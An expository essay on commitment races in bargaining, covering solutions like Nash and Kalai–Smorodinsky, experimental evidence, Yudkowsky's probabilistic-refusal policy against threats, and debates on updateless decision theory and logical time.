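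Both solutions pick one outcome from all those the parties could reach, starting from what each party gets without an agreement, which in the division game is nothing. The Nash solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement, which is xy if x and y are their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution first finds the most that each party could get in any feasible outcome that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. It then picks the efficient outcome at which both receive the same fraction of their own maximum.

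If every split of 100 units is possible, both solutions give 50 to each party. Suppose instead that the second party can receive at most 50, perhaps because it has no use for more. The Nash solution is still (50, 50), since no other available split gives a larger product than 50 × 50 = 2,500. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum. The maximums are now 100 and 50, so the first party gets about 66.7 and the second about 33.3, which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

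Each party can defend the standard that favours it. The second party can argue that the cap rules out only splits that neither of them was proposing, so it shouldn't change a division that was fair before. This argument relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the principles from which John Nash derived his solution. The first party can answer that the Nash solution gives the second the most it could have got, but gives the first only half of what it could have had. If each insists on the share that its own standard gives it, the first demands 66.7 and the second demands 50. The demands total 116.7, so both parties get nothing.

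If the standards were swapped, the demands would be 50 and 33.3, leaving 16.7 units unclaimed. So if two agents adopted different standards long before they met, and each was equally likely to end up on either side of the cap, half of such meetings would end in a clash. In the other half, some of the surplus would be wasted unless they found a way to share it.

Theories of rational bargaining don't single out one standard that everyone could adopt. As Crawford explains, when two equally impatient parties take turns making offers, their agreement approaches the Nash solution as they lose less from delay. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* centres its model on commitment and derives a different rule when parties lose a lot by backing down. That rule is Ehud Kalai's solution, which keeps the parties' gains in a fixed ratio and is distinct from the Kalai–Smorodinsky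 solution. Two agents could each study bargaining carefully and still disagree about what a reasonable party would demand.

Experiments by Alvin Roth and collaborators show people disagreeing in a similar way. Pairs of subjects bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets, each giving a 1% chance of winning a prize. The prize was typically $20 for one subject and $5 for the other. The pair could exchange proposals and messages freely, but both got nothing if they hadn't agreed by a deadline.

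When subjects knew only their own prizes, almost all agreed on 50 tickets each. When they knew both prizes, they could also use a second standard, equal expected winnings, which gave 80 tickets to the subject with the $5 prize. Agreements then averaged about halfway between the two standards and varied much more. A subject who insisted on 80 couldn't reach agreement with one who insisted on 50.

Crawford reports that in three of these experiments, 8% to 33% of bargains failed, depending on what the subjects knew. Failures were most common when both subjects knew enough to apply more than one standard, or when it wasn't public knowledge who knew what. Ignorance sometimes helped subjects agree. In one version, everyone knew that only the subject with the $20 prize had seen both prizes. These subjects usually refused to reveal their prize, which left the 50–50 division as the only standard that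 both could apply. Many subjects with the $5 prize suspected unfair treatment, but most settled for the 50–50 division.

Roth's subjects could talk and make concessions until the deadline, and up to a third of bargains still failed. Two agents that had bound themselves to their standards before meeting would have no such opportunity.

### Collisions between parties who judge the odds correctly

Much of the trouble in these examples comes from the parties misjudging each other. Economists usually assume instead that each party's beliefs match the probabilities with which the other acts. Under this assumption, a poor prior can't cause a collision, so their models can show whether accurate beliefs are enough to prevent one.

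Crawford built the first formal model of Schelling's idea in 1982, and Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, describes and extends it. Two parties announce their demands simultaneously. If the demands are incompatible, each party privately learns what it would cost to back down, which is either nothing or more than the whole sum at stake. Each then decides whether to stick to its demand or accept the other's offer. If both stick, they get nothing, and if both back down, they compromise. Crawford found that disagreement can occur in equilibrium. When a high cost of backing down is unlikely, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement.

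Disagreement is unavoidable when commitments usually fail, because a party whose opponent can probably back down has more reason to try an aggressive demand. Dutta's version of the model, which differs only in how the parties compromise, provides an example. Suppose the parties are dividing 100 and each has a 0.3 chance of a high cost. If both demand 50, each gets 50. If one party raises its demand to 65, it expects about 52. If both demand 65, each expects only 45.5, and 9% of the time neither can back down. But a party that went back to 50 on its own would expect only about 39.

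The result arises because each party hopes to be the one that can't back down when the other can. Dutta proved that, for any probability q that backing down has a high cost, there is an equilibrium in which the parties disagree with probability q². If q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of disagreement.

Dutta then changed two assumptions and got almost the opposite result. In many real disputes, both sides learn how much each would lose by backing down before they have to decide whether to do so. Dutta's example is the 2011 dispute between the Indian government and the campaigner Anna Hazare over an anti-corruption bill. When they made their demands, neither knew which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls soon showed that Hazare had far more to lose by backing down, and the government gave way.

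In this version of the model, the cost can also take intermediate values, and each party observes both costs with a very small error. Disagreement can't happen in equilibrium if the two parties face the same cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high enough. A party that raises its demand leaves less for the other to accept, so the other becomes more likely to stick to its own demand. When the parties face the same cost and their demands clash, a party that demands sufficiently more than the other is the one that has to back down, if either does, so each wants to make the smaller demand.

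Moderation is worthwhile when a party still decides, after the demands are known, whether to stick to its own. An updateless agent whose policy is to hold its demand whatever it learns has no such decision to make, so it resembles a party in Crawford's model for whom backing down always costs more than the sum at stake.

### When each side demands everything

In *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining*, Ellingsen and Miettinen (2008) studied commitments that leave no such choice. Two negotiators simultaneously decide whether to stay flexible or, at a small cost, bind themselves to a share of the surplus. A negotiator who commits gets that share if the other stays flexible. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus in some customary way, and if their commitments are incompatible, they get nothing.

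*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) explains why negotiators in this game don't commit to moderate demands. Suppose there are 100 units and the customary split is even. Nobody should incur a cost to commit to 50 or less, because a flexible negotiator does at least as well without it. An opponent who commits will therefore demand more than 50. A demand for 70 would clash with that just as a demand for 100 would, and it gets 30 less from a flexible opponent. Instead of always demanding 70, a negotiator would do better to demand 100 with probability 0.7 and otherwise stay flexible. Against a flexible opponent, this yields 85 on average before costs, compared with 70. It also does better against a committed opponent, because it incurs the cost of committing less often.

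Each negotiator is left to choose between demanding everything and staying flexible. If commitments never fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen find three outcomes. In two of them, one negotiator takes the whole surplus from a flexible opponent. In the third, both choose at random and conflict is very likely. If committing costs 1 unit, for example, each negotiator there commits 98% of the time, they clash in 96% of cases, and each expects just 1 unit.

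If commitments sometimes fail, the only remaining outcome is that both negotiators try to commit to taking everything. When each attempt succeeds with probability q, they clash with probability q². For example, if q is 0.9 and an attempt costs 1 unit, each negotiator expects 8.5 units after costs. Each would get 50 if both stayed flexible, but a negotiator who stayed flexible alone would expect only 5. When commitments never fail, a negotiator gains nothing by committing against an opponent who is sure to commit, but a small chance that the opponent's attempt will fail gives the negotiator something to gain.

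People in the laboratory were much more moderate. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had 288 students in Jena, Germany, bargain in pairs over €12 in each of 16 rounds, with a new partner each time. One member of each pair proposed a division and the other accepted or refused it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder nothing. In one version, both could first irrevocably commit to a minimum share without seeing the other's choice. Under the researchers' preferred theory, responders should commit to €10 and proposers should not commit. Instead, both tended to commit to €6, and pairs lost almost no money in the late rounds. They lost more in the version without commitments.

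This is good evidence that binding commitments needn't lead to ruin when both sides can see an obvious fair division. Even here, there were two fair divisions, since splitting the total equally gave each side €6, while splitting the gains from agreement equally gave the proposer €7 and the responder €5. If proposers had insisted on €7 and responders on €6, they would have failed to agree, but they settled on €6 each. Chlaß and Miettinen think reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity best explain this behaviour. The subjects also learned each round's result before meeting their next partner, so they could adjust to what others were doing. Two agents that each choose a policy once, before they know anything about each other, can't learn in this way.

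People don't always take the risk of a clash into account. In a related 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Chlaß and Miettinen discuss, responders committed in much the same way whether or not they knew about the proposer's commitment.

A long relationship can also make moderate demands rational for purely selfish players. In Pei's main model, two players divide a new surplus in every period, and if both stay flexible they repeat the last division they reached. Giving way today sets a precedent, which makes players less willing to give way to an extreme demand. Pei shows that when players are patient and committing lowers their payoffs only slightly, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period. If the default division doesn't depend on what the players did before, they go back to committing to everything or nothing. Even when it does, there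 are other equilibria, so each player still has to expect the other to demand half.

### The value of staying flexible

A party may also delay because it is unsure about the world, not just about the other party, and committing early would stop it from adapting. Spencer and Brander (1992), in *Pre-commitment and flexibility*, studied this choice for competing firms that have to decide on capacity while demand is uncertain. A firm that invests early can act as the leader, while one that waits can match its investment to demand. With linear demand and costs, they found that a firm that could have led prefers to wait if demand is volatile enough, because flexibility is then worth more than going first.

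The two firms from the earlier example illustrate this trade-off. When the price was 12 minus total output, a leader earned 18, while each firm earned 16 if they chose simultaneously. Suppose instead that 12 is only the average, and the true figure is equally likely to be 7 or 17. A leader who must choose before learning the figure still does best by making 6 units, and expects to earn 18. If both firms wait to learn the figure and then choose simultaneously, each expects to earn about 18.8, because each can produce more when demand is high and less when it is low. If the two possible figures are 9 and 15, each firm expects to earn only 17 by waiting, so the leader does better by committing.

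Uncertainty about demand gives each firm a reason to wait before committing, even if it doesn't trust the other. Demand, like an opponent's type, doesn't depend on how a firm would respond to learning it. But when demand is steady, the reason to wait disappears, and each firm would like to be the leader. If demand is known to be 12 and each firm commits to the leader's 6 units, expecting the other to respond with 3, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything.

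## Whether conditional and fairness-based policies end the race

An updateless agent chooses a whole policy, which can tie its action to anything it expects to learn, so its early commitment need not be a fixed output or a fixed bargaining demand. In the two-firm example, the demand figure is equally likely to be 7 or 17. A leader that fixed its output at 6 units expected to earn 18, and firms that waited expected about 18.8 each. A leader that commits to producing half of the figure, whatever it turns out to be, keeps the advantage of going first and still adapts to demand. It expects to earn about 21.1, provided that the other firm foresees this policy and responds to it.

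A policy can also be a conditional commitment, which depends on the other party. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* describes a classic example for the Prisoner's Dilemma, due to the economist Preston McAfee. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. McAfee's program cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise, so two players who submit it both cooperate, and a player who submits anything else against it meets defection. Later versions search for a proof that the other program will cooperate, so they can work even when the two programs are written differently.

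If an agent could set conditions in its commitment for every contingency it foresaw, it might commit as early as it liked without committing foolishly. But Kokotajlo argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that the pressure to commit early leaves agents too little time to work out good conditions.

### Chicken between policies

DiGiovanni's objection that two updateless agents are back in simultaneous Chicken applies even if they have had time to work out good conditions. He supposes that an agent can follow an updateless procedure when a critical bargain arrives and can convince others that it does, though he calls these big assumptions. Good conditions then prevent oversights, but an agent whose policy adapts to the other side's demand still gives that side a reason to demand more. Each agent therefore gains by adopting a policy that ignores the other's demand, even though that demand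 is the only fact that could have prevented a clash.

DiGiovanni later described in *Taboo “equilibrium”* how this could happen between agents that bargain through programs. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server that she and Bob both trust. Bob could read it and then write a program with a compatible demand. But Alice may have included a clause that raises her demand if Bob has looked, since someone who looks probably means to adapt. If her program can't detect whether he has looked, she can instead watch the server and register a high demand as soon as he does.

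Bob could instead not look, and write a program that lowers its own demand whenever the two demands are incompatible. Alice can prepare for that too, by adding a clause that demands more from any such program. Bob may then prefer a program that never lowers its demand, even though it risks a conflict. DiGiovanni concludes only that the ability to make conditional commitments doesn't guarantee compatible demands, not that clashes are inevitable or even rational.

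Chicken returns in a hypothetical case where the parties divide 100 units and each chooses between two programs. An adaptive program asks for 50 but accepts whatever remains if the demands clash. A firm program always asks for 90.

| | Bob's program is adaptive | Bob's program is firm |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's program is adaptive | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| Alice's program is firm | 90, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each party wants to be firm if the other is adaptive and adaptive if the other is firm. Alice does better with the firm program unless she thinks Bob is more than 80% likely to be firm. If both are firm 80% of the time, neither can gain by changing, but they clash in 64% of meetings and each expects only 18 units.

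The adaptive program gives others a reason to be firm because it will settle for so little. Suppose it refuses to go below 40, so a firm program can get at most 60. Being firm is then the better choice only if the other party is less than 20% likely to be firm. If both are firm 20% of the time, they clash in 4% of meetings and each expects 48. Limiting how far a party will adapt therefore makes the contest much milder, as long as the other party knows about the limit. An opponent that has already committed to demanding 90 will still clash with a party that has such a limit.

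### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher who devised a theory related to updateless decision theory, thinks commitment races happen only between agents who respond foolishly to an opponent that appears committed. If an agent responds in a way that gives its opponent nothing extra for making an unfair commitment, the opponent has no reason to rush to make one.

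*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) presents a policy of this kind, which Yudkowsky first explained in a work of fiction. Its simplest application is to the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder some part of $10 and keeps the rest if the responder accepts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who accepts any positive amount will receive $1 from a proposer who foresees this. A responder who refuses everything below $5 gives the proposer a reason to offer $5, but gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4 anyway.

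Under Yudkowsky's policy, a responder who thinks $5 is fair accepts an offer of $4 with a probability just under 5/6. The proposer keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so the proposer's expected payoff is just under 5/6 × $6 = $5, the amount an even split would bring. In general, the responder accepts an unfair offer of x dollars with a probability just under 5/(10 − x). The table gives the upper limit on this probability for each offer and the responder's expected payoff at that limit.

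| Offer | Proposer keeps | Upper limit on the probability of accepting | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | 1 | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 0.83 | $3.33 |
| $3 | $7 | 0.71 | $2.14 |
| $2 | $8 | 0.63 | $1.25 |
| $1 | $9 | 0.56 | $0.56 |

At these limits, the proposer would expect exactly $5 from every offer. The responder therefore stays a little below them, and further below for worse offers, so that the proposer expects less from a more unfair offer.

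Under Yudkowsky's policy, the responder refuses only as often as needed to make unfair offers unprofitable. A reader of Samin's post suggested instead accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. The proposer again does best by offering half, but the responder turns down 60% of $4 offers and half of all fair ones.

A proposer who thinks $5 is fair can also use this policy against a responder who insists on $6. The proposer can offer $6 with a probability just under 5/6 and otherwise offer less, knowing that the responder will refuse.

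This policy removes the usual advantage of committing first. The responder treats an offer of $4 the same whether the proposer has just thought of it or committed to it years ago. The proposer also can't gain by reasoning more cleverly about the responder, or by making a show of not reasoning at all, because the probability of acceptance depends only on the offer. An unfair offer may be an honest mistake, so Yudkowsky doesn't regard the refusals as punishment. The responder refuses just often enough that nobody can profit by pretending to make such a mistake.

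Still, if the roll means the responder should refuse $4, it has to give up $4 to follow the policy. An updateful responder would take the money, and a proposer who foresaw this would have no reason to be fair. So the policy works only if the responder will stick to it after the roll, as an updateless agent does, and the proposer can tell that it will.

### The same policy in Chicken

Two players in Chicken could flip a coin to decide who yields. With the payoffs from the earlier examples, each would expect −0.5, the average of 0 and −1. Suppose Alice is willing to flip a coin, but Bob commits to daring. If she always yields, he gets 0. If she dares back with probability s, he gets −10s on average. This is worse than the −0.5 he would expect from the coin flip when s is above 0.05, so Alice can make his commitment unprofitable by daring back just over 5% of the time.

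If Bob has committed anyway, this resistance lowers her expected payoff by about 0.45. She gets −1 when she yields and −10 when they crash, so she expects about 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (−10) = −1.45, compared with −1 if she always yielded.

The next table compares this policy with the two simpler ones. As before, p is the probability that Alice's opponent is stubborn. An ordinary opponent agrees to the coin flip because it foresees that Alice will resist often enough.

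| Alice's policy | Against an ordinary opponent | Against a stubborn opponent | Average if p = 0.05 | Average if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yield to a dare | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dare whatever it does | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −3 |
| Flip a coin, but resist a committed darer 5% of the time | −0.5 | −1.45 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

The third policy is the best whenever p is between about 5.5% and 53%. Always daring does better only when stubborn opponents are rarer than about 5.5%, and at p = 0.05 its advantage is slight. This is a strong point in favour of Yudkowsky's approach. An agent unsure how many stubborn opponents exist doesn't have to rely entirely on a good estimate, as it would if it had to choose between always daring and always yielding.

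Two agents that both follow the policy never crash, because both accept the coin flip. If one of them meets an opponent that has bound itself to dare, the two crash about one time in twenty. In the earlier collision, Alice and Bob had each bound themselves to dare, so a crash was certain.

If a crash is equally bad for both players, making it worse barely changes Alice's expected loss from this policy. If each player lost 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, Alice would need to resist only 0.05% of the time, and her expected loss compared with yielding would still be just under 0.5. Her expected loss is much larger when her opponent has much less to lose than she does. If she would lose 1,000 in a crash and her opponent only 10, she would still need to resist 5% of the time to deter the opponent, and she would expect to lose about 50 compared with yielding.

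She also needs to know roughly what the opponent has to lose. Samin advises an agent that knows nothing about a threatener's payoffs never to give in, and one that knows a little to give in seldom enough to be sure it doesn't encourage the threat. In Chicken, never giving in means always daring back, so an agent without this knowledge ends up with the policy that does worst against stubborn opponents.

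### What the opponent believed when it committed

These calculations assume that the opponent knew Alice's policy when it chose its own. DiGiovanni raised this point in a 2026 exchange with Samin. If Bob knows that Alice will resist, he has no reason to commit to a threat. But he may have committed earlier, when he expected her to follow some other policy. In hindsight his commitment was a mistake, though it may have been his best choice given what he expected, and Alice's resistance comes too late to prevent it.

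In the ultimatum game, whether the responder's policy deters unfair offers depends on the proposer's beliefs. Suppose Yudkowsky's responder accepts an offer of $4 out of $10 with probability 0.82. A proposer who is certain of this expects $4.92 from offering $4, so an even split is better. But if the proposer thinks there is more than about a 7% chance that the responder will accept anything, the $4 offer is worth more than $5 in expectation. Yudkowsky's responder deters only a proposer who is almost sure of facing it, because it refuses only slightly more often than necessary.

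A responder can allow for such doubts by refusing more often. If proposers typically think that 30% of responders will accept anything, the responder must accept $4 no more than 76% of the time, and $1 no more than 37% of the time. Refusal cannot deter a proposer who thinks that more than five in nine responders will accept anything, because offering $1 is then worth more than offering $5, even if every other responder refuses $1. How often to refuse therefore depends on what proposers believe, which the responder has to estimate from its own prior.

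One argument for the policy is that it limits the damage from a mistaken proposer. If the proposer offers $4 in the false belief that the responder will accept anything, they still reach a deal about five times in six. The responder gets about $3.30 on average, whereas it would get nothing if it never accepted less than half. The policy therefore insures the responder against opponents it fails to deter, at least in games where a small risk of conflict is enough to cancel their gain.

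In a 2023 essay, DiGiovanni described the underlying problem more generally, using what he called the Fair Policy, which is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This settles bargaining only if nearly all capable agents adopt the policy or the other party chooses a best response to it. DiGiovanni doubts that nearly all capable agents will adopt it, though that depends on how advanced agents come to reason. An agent that adopts it also can't be very confident that the other party will choose a best response. The agent refuses to adapt its own policy to the other party's to avoid being exploited, and the other party may refuse for the same reason.

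In the discussion of Samin's post, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, pointed out the same symmetry between a threatener and its target. Some differences may favour the target. For example, possible victims can cooperate against threats. The researcher thinks other differences favour the threatener, and isn't convinced that the balance is safe enough to leave alone.

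Yudkowsky would answer that a sufficiently capable agent can work out that firm threats fail against agents like itself. That would defeat Bob's reasoning if he worked it out before committing. But it wouldn't help Alice if Bob had already committed, or if he expected her to be less capable than she is.

### Two sincere ideas of fairness

The policy was designed for parties who may honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer thinks $4 is a fair offer and the responder thinks $5 is, about one bargain in six fails. If the proposer thinks $3 is fair, the figure rises to two in seven. These bargains fail even though both parties act in good faith, but the parties would lose more if the responder insisted on $5 every time.

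Yudkowsky's policy makes both parties much better off in the earlier disagreement between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards, but it doesn't recover the whole surplus. In that example, one party demanded 66.7 units and the other 50, so both got nothing. If the first party instead proposes 66.7 for itself and 33.3 for the second, and the second follows Yudkowsky's policy, the deal may go through. By the second party's standard, the first deserves only 50, so the second accepts with a probability just under 50/66.7, or 75%. On average, the first party gets about 50 and the second about 25, and about a quarter of the surplus is still lost.

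The parties might hope to do better by learning from their failures. In Yudkowsky's fictional version, children play the game repeatedly and come to share an idea of what is fair, so they refuse fewer and fewer offers. Samin thinks this is reasonable for children who are learning how much effort a task takes other people, but not for adults bargaining with aliens. An agent that adjusted its idea of fairness toward whatever others insisted on would give them a reason to insist on more, while one that never adjusted it would keep missing deals over the same disagreement. One reader suspected that in bargains with many more dimensions than dividing $10, an agent that never adjusted its idea of fairness might do almost as badly as one that never gave in.

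An earlier proposal, made by Yudkowsky in 2013, handles such disagreements without a die. Each party lists outcomes, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is a little worse for the other party and worse still for the party making the list. If the fair outcome gives both parties 100, for instance, the next might give the party making the list 98 and the other party 99, and the one after that 96 and 98. The parties move down their lists until they find an outcome they can both accept. They waste some of the surplus, but neither can gain by starting from a more self-serving idea of fairness, because the other party's concessions leave it no better off.

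In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni agrees that the procedure works if both parties adopt it, but doubts that both will. He imagines a bargain between Friendly, an AI system with humane values, and Clippy, one with very different values. Clippy doesn't mind conflict much and is confident that Friendly will back down if they have no procedure for avoiding conflict. Clippy stays out of the procedure because, if it joined, Friendly would no longer need to fear the worst kind of conflict and might then demand more.

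Friendly could promise not to demand more if Clippy joined. To trust this promise, Clippy would have to check what Friendly would have demanded if it had expected Clippy to stay out, which is harder than checking most promises. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy is overconfident that Friendly will back down, but showing this takes a further argument, because the procedure itself gives Clippy no reason to change its mind.

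### Offers that come one after another

The ultimatum game allows only one offer. A reader of Samin's post pointed out that Yudkowsky's policy needs some changes if the proposer can try again after a refusal. Suppose the responder judges each offer separately, using the probabilities in the first column of limits above. The proposer can start at $1 and raise the offer by a dollar after each refusal, until it reaches $5. On average, the proposer then keeps about $8.33 and the responder gets about $1.67.

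The responder could decide that after one refusal it will consider only fair offers, but a proposer can still exploit this policy by offering $1 and then, if necessary, $5, for an expected payoff of about $7.22. Samin suggests the responder should instead refuse every early offer, keep bargaining until the other side won't improve its offer, and use the die only then. It would also explain its policy to the other side and make clear that a refusal at that stage is final.

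But the proposer may have a good reason to come back, such as finding its best alternative disappointing or learning that the goods are worth more than it thought. If the responder refuses to reopen the bargain, both lose a deal that would have helped them. But if it is willing to reopen, a proposer who was only testing its resolve can pretend to have learned something new. The reader saw no way to allow honest second offers without rewarding dishonest ones, since the responder can't always tell them apart.

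Nobody in that discussion could derive the policy from a formal decision theory either. Samin presents it as what agents would do if they followed logical decision theories, a family that includes updateless decision theory. When a reader asked whether anyone could prove this, another recalled Yudkowsky describing it as an open problem. The arithmetic for a single offer is simple, but it depends on assumptions about which division is fair, who makes the last offer and what each side can observe. A formal theory would have to specify how an agent should settle these questions.

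### Yielding to a rock

Some threateners can't respond to the agent they threaten. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* says that the winners in thought experiments about commitment races are often so simple that they resemble rocks. Samin would have the agent treat a rock with the word "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, considering the demand and ignoring what is making it.

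A reader objected that any sensible driver would swerve to avoid a boulder rolling toward the car. The same goes for a charging animal that is too simple to predict what the driver will do. But if agents make exceptions for boulders and animals, other agents have a reason to imitate them. Samin replied that the right response depends on how the boulder got there. Swerving for a natural boulder doesn't cause more boulders to roll, so an agent should swerve. It should refuse to swerve if somebody sent the boulder, or turned into one, because they expected others to swerve.

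The same test separates threats from other unwelcome consequences. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is usually protecting its own interests, so a borrower who ignores the warning will lose the house without discouraging the bank. A company, however, may send a clerk who has no authority to improve an offer. The clerk behaves like a boulder, but the real opponent is the company, because it chose to send someone who couldn't negotiate.

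This reply is reasonable, but it makes the policy much less simple. An agent can no longer ignore the reasons for a demand, because it has to know whether the opponent made the demand hoping the agent would yield. An opponent who did so has a strong incentive to hide it, so the agent again has to tell stubborn opponents from ordinary ones that imitate them.

In the discussion under Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argues that no decision theory can do best against every opponent. She supposes that there is an ideal theory that always determines a single outcome. Two agents following it in Chicken would be in identical positions, so the outcome would have to give them equal prospects, as a coin flip does, and each would expect −0.5. But any sane theory yields to a rock that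 always goes straight, so the rock gets 0, which is more than an ideal agent expects against another ideal agent.

Yudkowsky's policy challenges one step of this argument. An agent that resists the rock slightly more than 5% of the time holds the rock's payoff to just under −0.5, so the rock no longer comes out ahead. But if the rock is a real rock, the agent has lowered its own payoff from −1 to −1.45 and deterred nobody. Yielding is best against a real rock and always daring was best against the predictor, so an agent could do best against both only if it could always tell a real rock from a predictor that had made itself into one.

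Dai replied that a rock is not a decision theory. Dai's puzzle was about agents who could choose what kind of agent to be. One example is a large population playing the Prisoner's Dilemma in random pairs, without knowing whom they have met. Most are updateless agents, who cooperate because their partners probably reason as they do. A few follow causal decision theory, the standard theory in which an agent considers only what its action will cause. They defect, and they do better than the rest because they nearly always meet a cooperator. A causal agent in this position has no obvious reason to become updateless, and the rock example doesn't explain why it should.

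Kosoy answered with a model of bargaining between learning agents. Each agent first demands the best outcome it can imagine, then gradually lowers its demands until it reaches an outcome it can secure alone or with others. If two very similar agents play Chicken repeatedly, they end up taking turns going straight. But agents can lower their demands at different speeds, and the slower one tends to get more. Kosoy compares lowering demands slowly to going straight and lowering them quickly to swerving. If agents can choose how to learn, they face something like Chicken again when they choose how hard to bargain.

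Kosoy described this work as unfinished and corrected some of its claims during the exchange. In the model, no prior does best in all situations, and agents with very different priors may fail to cooperate even in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kosoy accepted this as unavoidable, since a prior that suits one world will do badly in another. Dai replied that a solution that left the choice of prior arbitrary would be unsatisfying.

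## Why no general rule says when to stop learning

If the best policy depends on the prior, an agent needs a way to decide when to fix its prior and stop letting new facts change its plans. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024), Soto argues that no general rule for this, such as "learn all you can about the world, but nothing about your opponent", works for every agent. His argument covers both facts that an agent observes and facts that it can learn just by thinking.

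### The argument step by step

Soto wrote for a general audience and didn't number his premises, but his argument has roughly this form:

1. When an agent lets its action depend on a fact, it can respond better to some opponents, but other opponents can use this to steer it.
2. Whether the agent gains or loses overall depends on how likely it is to meet each kind of opponent, so the answer depends on its prior.
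3. An agent can learn about an opponent just by thinking about it.
4. The agent must therefore choose what its action will depend on before it has done the thinking that would show whether the choice is wise.
5. Agents with different priors will choose differently, so no rule that ignores an agent's beliefs can tell it when to stop learning.

In the earlier calculations for Chicken, the balance depends on the prior. Alice should dare if she thinks 5% of opponents are stubborn, but yield to a dare if she thinks 30% are. Two agents who differ only in this estimate can therefore adopt opposite policies without either reasoning incorrectly.

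Soto replaces the coin in counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi to show that thinking can have the same effect as observing. An even digit counts as heads and an odd digit as tails. The person offering the game shows that they didn't pick the digit because they knew it was even, perhaps by letting you choose its position at random. As with the coin, a policy of paying is worth $450 before you know the result, but an agent that calculates the digit first and acts on what it finds will refuse to pay.

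An opponent's decision is also the result of a calculation, so an agent that leaves its opponent's letter unopened may still work out the contents while preparing for the bargain.

For example, suppose Alice doesn't know how common stubborn opponents are. She thinks the share is equally likely to be 2% or 14%, and she could find out by thinking harder about the kinds of agent she might meet. If she commits now, she uses the average, 8%, and dares, for an expected payoff of −0.8. If she finds out first, she dares when the share is 2%, for −0.2, and yields when it is 14%, for −1. Her expected payoff is then −0.6, so thinking first seems to be worth 0.2.

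But by thinking about her opponents, she may work out what this one will do. If she then lets her choice depend on that, an ordinary opponent can count on her to yield, and she gets −1. If the chance of this is c, thinking first is worth −0.6 − 0.4c, which is better than committing now only if c is below one half. She therefore needs an estimate of c. To improve it, she would have to think about how closely opponents can follow her reasoning, which is the kind of thinking whose safety she is trying to judge, so at some point she has to rely on an estimate she hasn't checked.

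### Logical time

Researchers describe this kind of priority using logical time, which orders agents by who has reasoned about whom. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, imagines the rest of the game, sees that she would lose and moves something else. Her real move depends on the imagined game, so the imagined game is earlier in logical time, even though nobody plays it. The predictor in Alice's game moved before her by the clock but after her in logical time, because it worked out her policy before moving.

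An agent needs to be late in logical time to predict others. In Chicken, though, it gains by being early if its opponent is late enough to take its policy into account.

Wei Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists seven problems that work on updateless decision theory has exposed, most of them still wide open. One is that commitment races extend into logical time. Two parties who race by the clock might agree to open each other's letters at noon. Agreeing not to think about each other before noon is much harder, because neither can easily check what the other has already worked out.

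Dai added that it was unclear how to make the obvious remedy, logical updatelessness, work. A logically updateless agent judges its policies by the probabilities it held before doing the relevant calculations. It still does the calculations, but uses the results only in the ways its earlier beliefs recommended.

But those earlier beliefs may be very poor. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), Abram Demski treats thinking longer as a kind of updating, so an agent that wants to avoid updating has to rely on conclusions it reached quickly. The best available theory of uncertainty about mathematics guarantees almost nothing about the quality of beliefs formed in a short time. Unless an agent's early beliefs are good enough for it to recognise how poor they are, it might settle on a policy too soon.

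Demski describes an updateless agent as one that wants the option of moving first in every game, though it can always decide to wait. The agent also wants to know how everyone else would react before it chooses a policy. When two such agents meet, each wants to examine the other, but neither wants its policy to depend on what the other has decided. Demski calls the result "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Choosing a whole policy also takes more thought than choosing a single action, so the agents face a harder problem than usual with less time to think about it.

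An exchange in the discussion of Demski's post shows how extra reasoning power can put an agent at a disadvantage. One reader claimed that other agents can't exploit an agent for thinking more. To support this, the reader defined an agent that searches for proofs about its own actions. For each action, it finds the highest payoff it can prove it would get by taking that action, then takes the action with the highest guaranteed payoff. In Chicken, it swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve.

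Another reader asked how a human should play against this agent if it had enough computing power to simulate the human's decision. The human should drive straight. The agent would predict this, conclude that swerving guaranteed it the better payoff, and swerve. It would lose to a much weaker reasoner because of how well it could predict the human's choice.

Nothing in the agent's definition makes it deliberately crash into anyone who became reckless in order to exploit it. The first reader had hoped it would, because that would remove the incentive to become reckless, but eventually accepted that a human who trusts that the agent's mathematical axioms are consistent can safely drive on. The second reader also pointed out that thinking more can make an agent so hard to predict that it misses chances to cooperate.

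### Learning everything first

An agent doesn't have to act on what it knows, but Soto thinks the original problem returns if the agent learns everything and then decides which facts to use. Soto still thinks this is a natural way to try to avoid the choice.

Suppose Alice sees the predictor dare and then decides whether to use this fact. If she decides based on everything she now knows, she will use it and yield to avoid a crash, as the predictor foresaw. If she decides based on the probabilities she held before she looked, she may choose to ignore the dare, but she could have made the same choice without looking.

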